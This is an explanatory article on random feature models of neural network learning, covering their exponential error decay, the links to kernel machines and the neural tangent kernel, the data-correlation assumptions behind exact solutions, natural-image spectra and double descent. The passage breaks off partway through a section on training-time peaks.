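# Random feature models of neural network learning, and the data correlations they leave out

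## What is a random feature model, and why does it stand in for a neural network?

A random feature model is a simplified neural network. An ordinary neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training gradually changes all of them until the function's outputs match a set of examples. In a random feature model, most of the weights are set randomly and then stay fixed, and training changes only those in the last layer. This makes training simple enough to solve with pen and paper, which nobody can yet do for the networks people actually use. Theorists therefore study how fast the random feature model's error falls, how its performance improves with size and data, and how its weights move, and ask how much of this carries over to those networks.

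*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares solvable models of learning with the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which are simple enough to solve exactly and gave physicists their intuition about more complicated systems.

### The model

Take an input x, a list of d numbers (the pixels of an image, say). The model has N hidden units, and N is its width. Unit i has its own list of d random weights, uᵢ. It multiplies these with the entries of x, adds up the products to get uᵢ·x, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result, σ(uᵢ·x), is one random feature of the input. The output is a weighted sum of all the features:

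f(x) = w₁σ(u₁·x) + w₂σ(u₂·x) + … + w_N σ(u_N·x)

Training changes only the readout weights, the w's. E, Ma and Wu (2019) define the model this way in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties*, as a reference point for the ordinary two-layer network that starts from the same random numbers but also trains the u's.

The whole theory depends on the output being linear in the readout weights w, which means that doubling every weight doubles the output. The output can still be a complicated, curved function of x.

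### Why the error decays exponentially

Suppose there are P training examples, each an input with a target y. The training loss is half the average squared gap between f(x) and y over those examples. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and if the steps are tiny one can treat training time t as continuous. Each readout weight then changes at a rate equal to minus the average, over the examples, of the error f(x) − y times that weight's feature. Because f is linear in w, all N of these equations collapse into one:

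dw/dt = −C(w − w*)

Here w* is the setting of the readout weights with the lowest training loss, and C is an N-by-N table. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of feature i and feature j over the training examples. This table is the covariance of the features. (Statisticians subtract the averages first, which makes no difference for features that average zero.)

A covariance table has special directions, its eigenvectors, along which multiplying by C does nothing but stretch or shrink. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue, λₖ for the k-th direction, and it equals the average squared size of the features along that direction. Each such direction is a mode. If one measures the error w* − w along the modes, and writes vₖ for its size along mode k, the equations stop interacting:

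dvₖ/dt = −λₖvₖ, so vₖ(t) = vₖ(0) exp(−λₖt)

Strong modes learn faster than weak ones, each at its own fixed rate. The training loss exceeds its minimum by half the sum of λₖvₖ(0)² exp(−2λₖt) over all modes. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) builds its loss curves for random features from two ingredients, one of which is a sum of this form.

The derivation fails for an ordinary network because its features depend on hidden weights that also change during training. C therefore changes too, and w* has no fixed meaning.

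### A two-variable example

Suppose a model has two features. Each has an average square of 1, and their average product is 0.8, so when one is large the other usually is too. The covariance table has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). One mode is the sum direction, where the features rise and fall together, with eigenvalue 1.8. The other is the difference direction, with eigenvalue 0.2, which is small because the features usually have similar values, so their difference varies little.

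Suppose the target is the first feature alone, so the correct readout weights are (1, 0), and training starts from (0, 0). After one unit of time, the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.046, a 91% drop, but the weights are roughly (0.51, 0.33), still far from correct. The loss is low because training has removed most of the error along the sum but little of the error along the difference. Error along the sum halves every 0.39 units of time, while error along the difference takes 3.5 units to halve.

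The example has so far ignored noise, which real targets contain. Noise makes a second measure necessary, the test loss, which is the average error on fresh examples from the same source. Suppose the model trains on five examples whose targets carry random noise of variance 1, and suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the five have exactly the covariance above. The noise shifts the best-fitting weights away from the true ones, typically by 0.33 along the sum and by 1.0 along the difference. The model's initial error along the difference was only 0.71, so training to the end increases that error to about 1.0, and the test loss would be lower if that mode were left untrained.

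This shows up in the test loss, measured without the noise in the fresh targets, which no model could predict. Averaged over the training noise, the test loss starts at 0.5, drops to about 0.12 near t = 1, and climbs back to 0.20 if training continues, while the training loss falls the whole time. This is overfitting, and stopping early is one way to prevent it. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gives the same argument for wide networks: the modes with small eigenvalues are typically the noisier ones, and a run that stops early ends before the network fits them.

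*Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that the test loss of a random feature model can rise partway through training even without any noise, when the number of features is close to the number of examples.

### From fast kernel machines to a theory of networks

The random feature model began as a way to speed up kernel machines, which many practitioners relied on in the 2000s. The best known is the support vector machine. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. To predict the output for a new input, a kernel machine adds up its similarities to the training inputs, each multiplied by a trained coefficient. Kernel machines can approximate almost any function, but they use a table of similarities between every pair of training examples, which grows with the square of the number of examples, P. Training on half a million examples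 could take days on a powerful workstation.

*Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) proposed replacing the kernel with random features. In its main method, each feature projects the input onto a random direction u, adds a random shift, and takes the cosine. The product of two inputs' features, averaged over many random directions, approaches k(x, x′) if the directions are drawn from the right distribution, which for the common Gaussian kernel is also Gaussian. The approximation improves quickly as features are added. With 1,000 random features, the chance that the estimate for a given pair is off by more than 0.1 is under 1.4%. The model is then fit by ordinary linear regression on the features.

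On a census-based classification task with 32,000 examples, the cosine features took 9 seconds and got 14.9% of the test cases wrong, while an exact support vector machine took 7 minutes and got 15.1% wrong. On a forest-cover dataset of 522,000 examples, the cosine features got 11.6% wrong, while the exact machine got 2.2% wrong. Another kind of random feature, which sorts inputs into randomly placed grid cells, matched the exact machine's error rate and took 25 minutes, compared with 44 hours for the exact machine.

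Rahimi and Recht started from a kernel and looked for random features to imitate it. Theorists of neural networks later ran the argument in the other direction. They started from a random hidden layer and asked which kernel it imitates. To see the answer, divide the model's output by √N, so that it stays a sensible size as the width grows, and work out how gradient descent changes the prediction at any input x. The rate of change is minus the average, over the training examples x′, of the error at x′ times

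K(x, x′) = (1/N) [σ(u₁·x)σ(u₁·x′) + … + σ(u_N·x)σ(u_N·x′)]

The readout weights no longer appear, and the prediction depends on the random features only through this similarity score, which is an average over N random units. As N grows, the average converges to a fixed number for each pair of inputs, whatever the random draw. A very wide random feature model is therefore equivalent to learning with a fixed kernel. The matrix of similarities between training examples, divided by P, has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance C.

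For ReLU units with standard Gaussian weights, the kernel has an exact formula. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, it is [(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ]/(2π), which equals 0.5 when the inputs coincide, about 0.16 when they are at right angles, and 0 when they point in opposite directions.

### What happens if the hidden weights train too

Jacot and colleagues extended this picture to networks in which every weight is trained. Any smooth function of the weights is approximately linear near their initial values, so one can replace the network with its linear approximation there. This approximation is again a weighted sum of fixed features, which are now the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. The corresponding similarity score for two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, which multiplies their slopes for each weight and adds up the products.

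In a real network, the slopes change as the weights change, so the kernel changes too. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the neural tangent kernel stops depending on the random starting weights and stays constant throughout training. They tested this on 512 handwritten digits, using a task whose initial error lay along a single mode with eigenvalue 0.00108, and trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The error of wider networks followed the predicted exponential decay more closely. The narrow networks learned faster than the theory predicts, probably because their kernels grew during training.

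The kernel stays fixed because each unit, and so its feature, barely changes when N is large. With the output divided by √N, each of the N units needs to shift by only about 1/√N to change the output by a fixed amount, because the small contributions add up. If the output is divided by N instead, each unit must move by a fixed amount to have the same effect, so the features change. Simon and colleagues describe these two scalings as the lazy and rich limits of infinite width. In the lazy regime, the network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation. Feature learning, which happens in the rich regime, requires at least that the hidden units' responses to a given input change during training.

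A model doesn't have to be wide to be lazy. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. The distance the weights move is then inversely proportional to the constant, because a tiny movement changes the output enough to fit the data.

E and colleagues proved that if a two-layer network is wide enough, its training loss falls exponentially, even when the targets are random, and the network stays close to a kernel method throughout training. Their proof requires a width that grows at least as the sixth power of the number of examples, which means something like 10¹⁸ units for 1,000 examples. The proof doesn't show that this width is necessary, and the digit experiment suggests that far smaller networks already come close to lazy behaviour.

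### Three models that are easy to confuse

A lazy network and a random feature model are both linear models in fixed features, but their features differ. In a two-layer network, the readout weights contribute the random feature kernel given above to the neural tangent kernel, and the hidden weights contribute a second kernel that depends on the derivative of σ. In the lazy regime each hidden weight moves by a negligible amount, but there are so many of them that their joint effect on the output is not negligible. A random feature model leaves out this contribution because it keeps the hidden weights fixed. With 1,000 input dimensions and 1,000 hidden units, it trains 1,000 parameters, while the linearised network trains 1,001,000.

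Theorists often accept the loss because the random feature model is simpler and seems to behave similarly. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) presents it as a particularly simple limiting case of a linearised network, and one expected to behave like that network when both have the same number of trained weights.

The gap between either of them and a fully trained network is larger. Chizat and colleagues trained a widened ResNet (a common image network) in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it classified 91.0% of the test images correctly. In the lazy regime, the same architecture got 56.7%. Some of that gap comes from slow optimisation, because the lazy network reached only 55.0% on its own training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to very uneven eigenvalues. A linearised network with an architecture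 designed around the problem had reached 77.4%, and a linear classifier on fixed random features had reached 84.2%, both still well short of 91.0%.

*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (2019) gives a starker case. If the target is the output of a single hidden unit, gradient descent on a single unit learns it efficiently, while a random feature model needs a number of units that grows exponentially with the input dimension d.

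So the random feature model is a poor stand-in for a network that relies on adapting its features, but a decent one for a network whose weights stay near their starting values. Some practically important training may be of the second kind. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training an already capable model a little further on a narrower task) happens in a nearly linear regime.

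### What "solvable" means

The exponentials above give the training curve for any one dataset and draw of random weights, but using them requires building the table C and computing its eigenvalues numerically. Theorists call the model solvable because they can also predict the curve without simulating anything, from the sizes N, P and d, the eigenvalues of the underlying distribution, and the target. They can do this by averaging over the draws, since the loss curve of a large model hardly depends on which examples and random weights were drawn.

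Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, show what such a solution looks like. If one leaves out weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and scales time as above, the average error along mode k obeys

dvₖ/dt = −λₖ ∫ K(t − s) vₖ(s) ds

where the integral runs over the training so far, λₖ is now the eigenvalue for the whole distribution rather than the sample, and K is here a memory function. It describes how a limited sample of data makes each mode's error depend on its own past, and its effect is to slow learning down. All the modes share the same K. To find it, one solves a single equation with a single unknown at each frequency, however many thousand modes there are. When examples far outnumber modes the memory disappears and the plain exponentials come back.

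A companion equation gives the spread of each error around its average, and the two equations together give the test loss. Kramp and colleagues compared the predicted averages with simulations mode by mode. Bordelon and Pehlevan did the same for the loss curves of linear regression with 1,000 variables, and their theory accurately described the simulated curves. Their method, dynamical mean-field theory, comes from the physics of disordered materials and replaces many interacting variables with one typical variable and a few averages that change over time. To make the averaging work, Kramp and colleagues assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution and that the training examples are drawn independently.

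## What kinds of correlation does data have, and which do the models assume away?

Solving a random feature model requires assumptions about the data, which theorists often sum up by calling the data "uncorrelated". The word can mean four different things, and a model can leave out one kind of correlation while including the others.

### Four kinds of correlation

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. This is a correlation between pairs of variables within an input, and it appears in the inputs' covariance matrix. For isotropic inputs, the off-diagonal entries of this matrix are zero and the diagonal entries are all equal. Uncorrelated variables with unequal variances aren't isotropic, because rotating the axes can make them correlated.

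Three variables can depend on each other even when no two of them do. For example, if two fair coins are each scored +1 or −1 and a third variable is the product of their scores, any two of the three variables are independent, so their covariance is the same as for three separate coins. But the product of all three is always 1, while for three separate coins it averages 0. Statisticians measure such higher-order correlations with cumulants. For variables that average zero, the third cumulant is the average product of three variables, and the fourth is the average product of four, minus the part that pairs account for. In a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant beyond the second is zero, so the mean and covariance determine the whole distribution.

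The third kind of correlation is between the inputs and the labels. In the earlier example of two correlated features, the error shrinks nine times as fast along their sum as along their difference, so a model learns a target equal to the sum much sooner than one equal to the difference. The inputs are identical in both cases, but the first target aligns with the direction in which they vary most.

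Finally, one training example can carry information about another. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, and two passages from one book share a subject and a style. Theorists who treat training examples as independent assume that seeing one gives no information about the others.

### Why theorists make the assumptions

Each mode's error decays exponentially for any training set, however correlated. Theorists need the assumptions only when they average over all possible training sets.

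Independence is what makes this average manageable. The training set affects the readout weights only through sums over the examples, and the averages in dynamical mean-field theory have the form ⟨exp[g(x₁) + … + g(x_P)]⟩, where g(x) is the contribution of one example and the angle brackets stand for the average. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent variables the average of a product is the product of the averages:

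⟨exp[g(x₁) + … + g(x_P)]⟩ = ⟨exp g(x)⟩^P

This reduces a problem about P examples to a problem about one. If g is +1 or −1 with equal probability, two independent examples give 1.54², or about 2.38, but two copies of the same example give 3.76. Calculating the second value requires a description of how the two examples are related, in addition to the formula for a single example.

The one-example average is still difficult, since it can depend on every detail of how the features vary. This is where Gaussian features help. In the random feature model, g is a sum of products of two features. With only one feature ψ, of variance λ, it has the form aψ²/2 for some number a, and if ψ is Gaussian then

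⟨exp(aψ²/2)⟩ = 1/√(1 − aλ)

as long as aλ is below 1. The variance is the only property of ψ on the right-hand side. If ψ takes just the two values √λ and −√λ, it has the same variance, but the average is exp(aλ/2). At aλ = 0.5, the Gaussian feature gives 1.41 and the two-valued feature gives 1.28, so in general the variance isn't enough.

With N Gaussian features, the same calculation gives one over the square root of a determinant, which depends on the features only through their covariance. In the theory of Kramp and colleagues, the average over training sets is this expression raised to the power P, the number of examples. The whole dataset therefore reduces to N eigenvalues, P, and the target.

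Real features are rarely Gaussian, but assuming that they are can still give the right answer in some settings. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, found that replacing their random features, which were far from Gaussian, with Gaussian variables gave the same test error in the limit of large sizes. This is an instance of Gaussian equivalence.

Isotropy simplifies things further by making all directions alike. Mei and Montanari draw each input uniformly from the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, so their formula for the test error depends on the length of a linear target but not its direction. Otherwise, it depends only on the ratios N/d and P/d, the noise level, the penalty on large weights, and a few averages of the nonlinearity σ.

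Isotropy also simplifies the kernel. If a kernel depends on two inputs only through their product x·x′, its modes for isotropic inputs are polynomials. In 1,000 dimensions, there are 500,500 modes of degree two, all with the same eigenvalue. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, studied Gaussian inputs with unequal variances s₁, s₂ and so on. They showed that if the inputs still spread over many directions, the mode for variables i and j has an eigenvalue proportional to sᵢsⱼ, so the degree-two eigenvalues vary over a wide range. In this case, the quadratic part of the target can no longer be treated as a single component that the model learns all at once.

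### Which models leave out which correlations

Theorists first dropped the assumption that inputs are isotropic. According to Kramp and colleagues, Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky solved the training dynamics of linear regression in 2020 for Gaussian inputs with no correlations. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) gives the test error of random feature regression for Gaussian inputs with a general covariance, which may differ between training and testing. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, derived loss curves for a linear network on Gaussian inputs whose covariance eigenvalues follow a power law. They assumed the network's initial error is equally large in every direction, which rules out any special alignment with the target. Kramp and colleagues and Rizzi and colleagues allow the target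 to favour some directions over others.

The table shows which kinds of correlation each solution can include.

| Solution | Pairs of variables | Three or more variables | Strong directions and the label | One example and another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay for one given training set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mei and Montanari: random features, inputs on a sphere | No | Negligible | No | No |
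| *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*: random features, Gaussian inputs | Yes | No | No, the target is random | No |
| Levi and Oz: linear network, Gaussian inputs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kramp and colleagues: Gaussian features | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rizzi and colleagues: kernel regression, Gaussian inputs | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Levi and Oz end their paper by saying that the random feature model "lacks data-data correlations". This is true of Mei and Montanari's model, which they cite, but not of all random feature models. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* had included correlations between input variables two years earlier. The idea is much older in linear models. Kramp and colleagues trace it to a 1996 paper by Halkjær and Winther on how the modes of the input covariance affect gradient descent.

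Some of the papers Levi and Oz cite for this claim don't fit it. One, by Maloney, Roberts and Sully, models linear regression with power-law eigenvalues. Another is about the hidden manifold model, whose inputs are correlated by construction. Levi and Oz do add that the literature on neural scaling laws has introduced correlations "to some extent".

The earliest exact solutions assumed isotropic inputs. Many later ones include pairwise correlations, but most of these still leave out higher-order correlations and treat training examples as independent. The last column of the table has the fewest exceptions. Some theory covers dependent examples, but it doesn't include any of the models in the table that average over datasets.

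### Correlated pixels make independent examples look alike

The phrase "data-data correlations" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to correlations between variables or between examples. The two are easy to confuse because correlations between variables make even independent examples resemble each other.

Take two independent inputs x and x′ that average zero and have covariance S. Their product x·x′ also averages zero, but its typical size depends on S. If one holds x′ fixed and averages (x·x′)² over x, the result is x′·Sx′. Averaging that over x′ gives Tr S², the sum of the squared eigenvalues of S. The average squared length of an input is Tr S, the sum of the eigenvalues. Dividing the typical size of the product by the average squared length gives the typical overlap:

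√(Tr S²) / Tr S

An overlap near 0 means two inputs are almost at right angles, and an overlap near 1 or −1 means they lie almost along the same line. For isotropic inputs, the formula gives a typical overlap of 1/√d, which is about 0.03 when d = 1,000. For the same d, the typical overlap is 0.17 if the eigenvalues fall as 1/k and 0.43 if they fall as k^(−1.5).

Adding dimensions makes isotropic inputs less alike but hardly affects strongly correlated ones. With a million dimensions, the isotropic overlap drops to 0.001, while for eigenvalues falling as k^(−1.5) it only drops to 0.42. Rizzi and colleagues use a related quantity, the participation ratio, which is one over the square of the typical overlap and roughly counts the directions in which the inputs vary. At d = 1,000 it is 1,000 for isotropic inputs and about 5 for eigenvalues falling as k^(−1.5). They call anisotropy weak when the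 exponent is below 1, where this effective dimension keeps growing with d, and strong when the exponent is above 1, where it stays bounded.

Correlated variables don't make the examples dependent. If photographs in a collection differ mainly in overall brightness, two photographs picked independently will have a large positive or negative overlap, but knowing the first doesn't help predict the second. Similar examples can therefore be independent. The table of similarities between examples has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance, up to a constant factor, so correlated variables can give it large eigenvalues even when the examples are independent.

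### What real datasets look like

Real inputs are far from isotropic. For *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek photographed woods in New Jersey in spring, mostly trees, rocks, hillside and a stream. They took 45 wide-view and 25 narrow-view pictures, each 256 by 256 pixels, and measured the power spectrum of the log brightness. A power spectrum treats an image as a sum of waves and gives the average squared size of the waves at each spatial frequency. Low frequencies correspond to large smooth patches and high frequencies to fine detail.

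If the pixels were uncorrelated, the spectrum would be flat. Ruderman and Bialek found that it fell with frequency k as 1/k^(2−η), with η = 0.19 ± 0.01, over a roughly 300-fold range of frequencies.

If image statistics are the same at every position, the waves are the eigenvectors of the pixel covariance, and the power spectrum gives its eigenvalues. The number of waves with frequency below k grows as k² in a two-dimensional image, so the i-th strongest wave has a frequency proportional to √i. The eigenvalues then fall roughly as i^(−0.9). If that held for all 65,536 pixels, the typical overlap between two of these photographs would be about 0.07, compared with 0.004 for uncorrelated pixels.

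According to *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012), very different natural scenes, not just woods, have similar power-law spectra, and so do mammograms, although X-rays form images in a completely different way. The mammogram spectra are typically steeper. Rizzi and colleagues cite evidence that in text, correlations between pairs of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) also approximately follow a power law.

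Levi and Oz measured the covariance of five standard image collections: handwritten digits, clothing, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a reduced version of ImageNet, and celebrity faces. In every one, the first ten or so eigenvalues were large and irregular. A long stretch of eigenvalues then fell as i^(−b), with the spectral exponent b between 1 and 1.5, followed by a tail of very small ones. For uncorrelated Gaussian data, the eigenvalues were nearly equal. As they added more random noise to the clothing images, the exponent fell from about 1.25 to 0.

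They also tried to reproduce the real spectra with artificial data. They took a table in which the correlation between two variables depends only on how far apart they are in a list, and used its singular values (a generalisation of eigenvalues) as the variances of Gaussian inputs. By tuning one exponent, they could match the long middle stretch of the spectrum and the density of eigenvalues there for the clothing images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The published version, *The Underlying Universal Statistical Structure of Natural Datasets* (Levi and Oz, 2025), again reports that Gaussian data with long-range correlations reproduce the power law.

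The match leaves out the first ten or so directions, which a model learns fastest. A theorist could add them, since a Gaussian distribution can have any covariance.

Levi and Oz also compared the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues with a prediction from random matrix theory. Real images, correlated Gaussian data and uncorrelated Gaussian data all matched it. This result supports the use of random matrix theory, but the gaps can't be used to measure how correlated a dataset is.

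### Does a power-law spectrum prove higher-order structure?

The philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that neural networks generalise well partly because real data have rich structure beyond pairwise correlations. They cite Levi and Oz's spectra as evidence. They reason that a Gaussian distribution is fully described by its mean and variance, so the gap between real images and uncorrelated Gaussian data is "an indication that statistics beyond the first two moments are needed" to classify the images.

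This doesn't follow, because the eigenvalues come from the covariance, which is itself a second moment. Real images differ from *uncorrelated* Gaussian data, but the same spectrum appears in *correlated* Gaussian data, which have no higher-order correlations. Every covariance is the covariance of some Gaussian distribution, so a spectrum of any shape is compatible with Gaussian data. Batterman and Woodward come close to saying so when they note that Levi and Oz study second moments and that the real and correlated Gaussian datasets share the same scaling.

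Their paper illustrates how little the spectrum depends on anything else. When Ruderman converted all his grey-scale pictures to pure black and white, η only moved from 0.19 to 0.20, even though a pixel with only two possible values is very far from Gaussian.

Ruderman and Bialek instead used a Gaussian model with the measured spectrum to find an upper limit on how much information the eye's receptors could convey about natural scenes. They chose a Gaussian because it has the most entropy of any distribution with a given spectrum. The spectrum alone doesn't rule out Gaussian images, so such a model was possible.

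Real images have higher-order correlations, but the evidence comes from other work. For example, *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* uses the power spectrum of natural scenes as evidence of spatial correlations, and the histogram of light intensities as evidence that the scenes aren't Gaussian.

Ruderman and Bialek's own histograms are stronger evidence. Very bright and very dark pixels were much more common than in a Gaussian distribution, and the histogram's shape barely changed when the contrast was averaged over blocks of up to 32 by 32 pixels. If the individual pixels were non-Gaussian but had only pairwise correlations, averaging would have quickly made the histogram close to Gaussian. The excess in the tails can be measured by the fourth cumulant divided by the square of the variance. In that case, this ratio would be at least 1,000 times smaller for the average of about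 1,000 positively correlated pixels than for a single pixel. Since the excess persisted, many pixels must depend on each other in ways the covariance doesn't capture.

Ruderman and Bialek suggest that this comes from images having regions of high and low contrast, much as music has loud and quiet passages. Two points in the same region may be uncorrelated, because knowing that one is brighter than average doesn't tell you whether the other is, but they still tend to be extreme together. When Ruderman and Bialek subtracted the local average from each pixel and divided by the local standard deviation, the histogram became nearly Gaussian.

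Batterman and Woodward turned images of handwritten digits into black and white and computed, for each digit, the probability that two pixels a given distance apart are both white. They then did the same for three pixels, with the third at a fixed offset from the first. The three-pixel plots looked more distinct between digits, such as fours and sevens. This is suggestive, but it relies on comparing plots by eye. The probability that three pixels are all white also depends on how often each one is white and how pairs are correlated. Without subtracting those contributions, as cumulants do, it's hard to tell how much of the greater difference between digits comes from triples.

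A cleaner test compares a dataset with a copy that has the same mean and covariance but lacks the higher-order correlations. Any difference in how well a model learns from the two must come from those correlations. Batterman and Woodward describe experiments in which Refinetti and colleagues trained several kinds of networks on such copies of CIFAR-10. The results, which Batterman and Woodward call somewhat preliminary, suggest that networks learn from means and covariances first and from higher-order correlations later.

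## What does the model predict when inputs have no correlations?

Mei and Montanari calculated the test error that a random feature model reaches at the end of training on isotropic inputs. They let N, P and d grow together at fixed ratios, a limit called the proportional regime. A result for P/d = 3 then covers both 300 examples in 100 dimensions and 3,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions. They chose the readout weights by ridge regression, which minimises the training loss plus a penalty on large weights. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the one that gradient descent reaches from zero initial weights.

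### The test error peaks when width equals examples

Suppose the target is a linear function of the inputs with variance 1 and no noise, the features are ReLU units, and there are three examples per input dimension. A model that always outputs zero has a test error of 1. As the penalty approaches zero, Mei and Montanari's formula gives the following errors.

| Width divided by examples (N/P) | Test error |
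|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.044 |
| far larger | 0.028 |

As the model gets wider, the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a shape called double descent. The peak is at N = P, the interpolation threshold, where the model first has enough weights to fit every training example exactly. The error is lowest at widths far above the number of examples, where traditional statistical advice is to expect severe overfitting. Simulated models closely matched the predicted curve.

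### Weak modes cause the peak

The simplest model with such a peak is linear regression on M uncorrelated features of variance 1, with P independent examples. With unlimited examples, every eigenvalue of the covariance C would be 1 and all errors would decay at the same rate. A limited sample spreads the eigenvalues out. Along any direction chosen in advance, the average squared feature over 1,000 Gaussian examples is close to 1, typically within 0.045. But there are so many ways to combine 900 features that some combination is close to zero on all 1,000 examples, and gradient descent learns almost nothing about it.

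To find how small the smallest eigenvalue gets, define g(z) as the average of 1/(z + λₖ) over all M modes, and write q for M/P. Bordelon and Pehlevan derive an equation for g by adding one feature and then one example to a large system and calculating how the rest responds. In the limit of large sizes,

g = 1/(z + 1/(1 + qg))

With unlimited data, q is 0 and g is 1/(z + 1), as it should be if every eigenvalue is 1. With limited data, a typical direction behaves as if its eigenvalue were 1/(1 + qg) instead. Rearranging gives

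z = 1/g − 1/(1 + qg)

Now lower z from a large positive value. All the terms in the average grow, so g grows, until z reaches minus the smallest eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore minus the lowest value that the right-hand side takes for positive g. Setting its derivative to zero gives 1 + qg = √q·g when M is below P, and substituting this back gives z = −(1 − √q)². So

smallest eigenvalue = (1 − √(M/P))²

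The equation's other solution gives the largest eigenvalue, (1 + √(M/P))². The eigenvalues between these two values follow the Marchenko-Pastur law.

The error along a mode with eigenvalue 1 shrinks to 37% of its starting size in one unit of time. At M/P = 0.5, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.086, so the error along the slowest mode takes about 12 units to shrink that much. At M/P = 0.9, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.0026, and the same reduction takes about 380 units.

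Weak modes also amplify noise. Label noise of variance σ² pushes the weight along a mode with a typical strength of √(λσ²/P), while the pull back towards the correct weight is proportional to λ. As λ shrinks, the pull weakens faster than the push. The two balance at a typical distance of √(σ²/(Pλ)) from the correct weight, which also gives the noise shifts in the earlier two-feature example.

Because the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the extra test error is the sum of these squared distances, (σ²/P) Σ 1/λₖ, which equals σ²q·g(0). Setting z = 0 in the equation for g gives g(0) = 1/(1 − q), so

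extra test error from noise = σ² M/(P − M)

This equals the noise variance at M/P = 0.5, nine times the noise variance at 0.9, and 99 times at 0.99.

When M exceeds P, M − P of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. Gradient descent never moves the weights along those modes, so noise in the training data doesn't affect them. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue is again (1 − √(M/P))², which is 0.17 at M = 2P and 4.7 at M = 10P. The noise error falls to σ² P/(M − P). In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017), Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky describe the gap between zero and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue as a natural protection against overfitting. The gap is small only when the number of examples is close to the number of features.

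### Stopping early avoids most of the damage

Along a weak mode, the weight fits noise as slowly as it fits the signal. After time t, the noise has shifted the weight along a mode by a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of its final shift. With 900 features, 1,000 examples, a target of variance 1 and label noise of variance 1, the test error, measured against noiseless targets, starts at 1, falls to about 0.61 after one unit of time, and rises to 9 if training runs to the end. Ridge regression with the best penalty reaches 0.59, only slightly better than stopping after one unit of time.

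Liao and Couillet (2018), in *The Dynamics of Learning*, found the same benefit with random matrix theory.

### Why the peak appears even without noise

The test errors in the table were computed without noise, yet the error was infinite at N = P because N random features can't represent the target exactly. Let r be the share of the target's variance that the features would leave unexplained even with unlimited data. When data is limited, this remainder acts like noise, so the amplification formula applies with σ² = r.

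The formula was for uncorrelated features, and random features are correlated. But when features are fewer than examples, mixing or rescaling them changes the fitted weights without changing the fitted function, and one can always mix correlated Gaussian features into uncorrelated ones. Random features aren't Gaussian either, but Gaussian equivalence takes care of this. The total test error below the threshold is the remainder plus its amplification:

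r + r N/(P − N) = r/(1 − N/P)

In the table, r is 0.31 at N = 0.5P, and the amplification factor of 2 gives an error of 0.62. At N = 0.9P, r falls to 0.16, but the factor rises to 10, so the error is 1.6. Adding features reduces what the model can't represent, but it also increases the amplification until N reaches P.

Statisticians split test error into bias and variance. Mei and Montanari define variance as the part that comes from label noise. In ordinary linear regression, only the variance diverges at the threshold. Mei and Montanari showed that the bias also diverges in the random feature model, which matters because many machine learning tasks have almost no label noise.

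Bordelon and Pehlevan solved a linear version of the model, in which each feature is a random combination of the d inputs. In this version, r is 1 − N/d, and the peak disappears once both N and P exceed d, because the model can then learn the target perfectly. When N equals P and both are below d, the test loss keeps growing in proportion to √t.

A nonlinear feature always has a part that a linear function of the input cannot fit. For an isotropic input, a ReLU feature is the sum of a constant, a linear part with a standard deviation of 0.50 and a nonlinear part with a standard deviation of 0.30. The nonlinear part is uncorrelated with every linear function of the input, and in the proportional regime it behaves like independent Gaussian noise.

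This noise in the features can also help, because in a very wide model it acts roughly like a built-in penalty on large weights, which Mei and Montanari call self-induced regularisation. Whether an added penalty helps depends on the ratio of the variance of the target's linear part to the variance of everything else in the labels. For ReLU features, an added penalty helps only when this ratio is below (0.50/0.30)², or about 2.75. Above that value, the built-in penalty is already more than enough, so the best added penalty is zero. With the best penalty at each width, the peak vanishes and the test error falls steadily as the model gets wider.

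### How the peaks develop during training

Bodin and Macris, in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (2021), extended the solution to every moment of training, for Gaussian isotropic inputs and a noisy linear target. They write the test error as integrals over the eigenvalues of the feature covariance, in which training time enters through factors such as

(1 − exp(−λt))/λ

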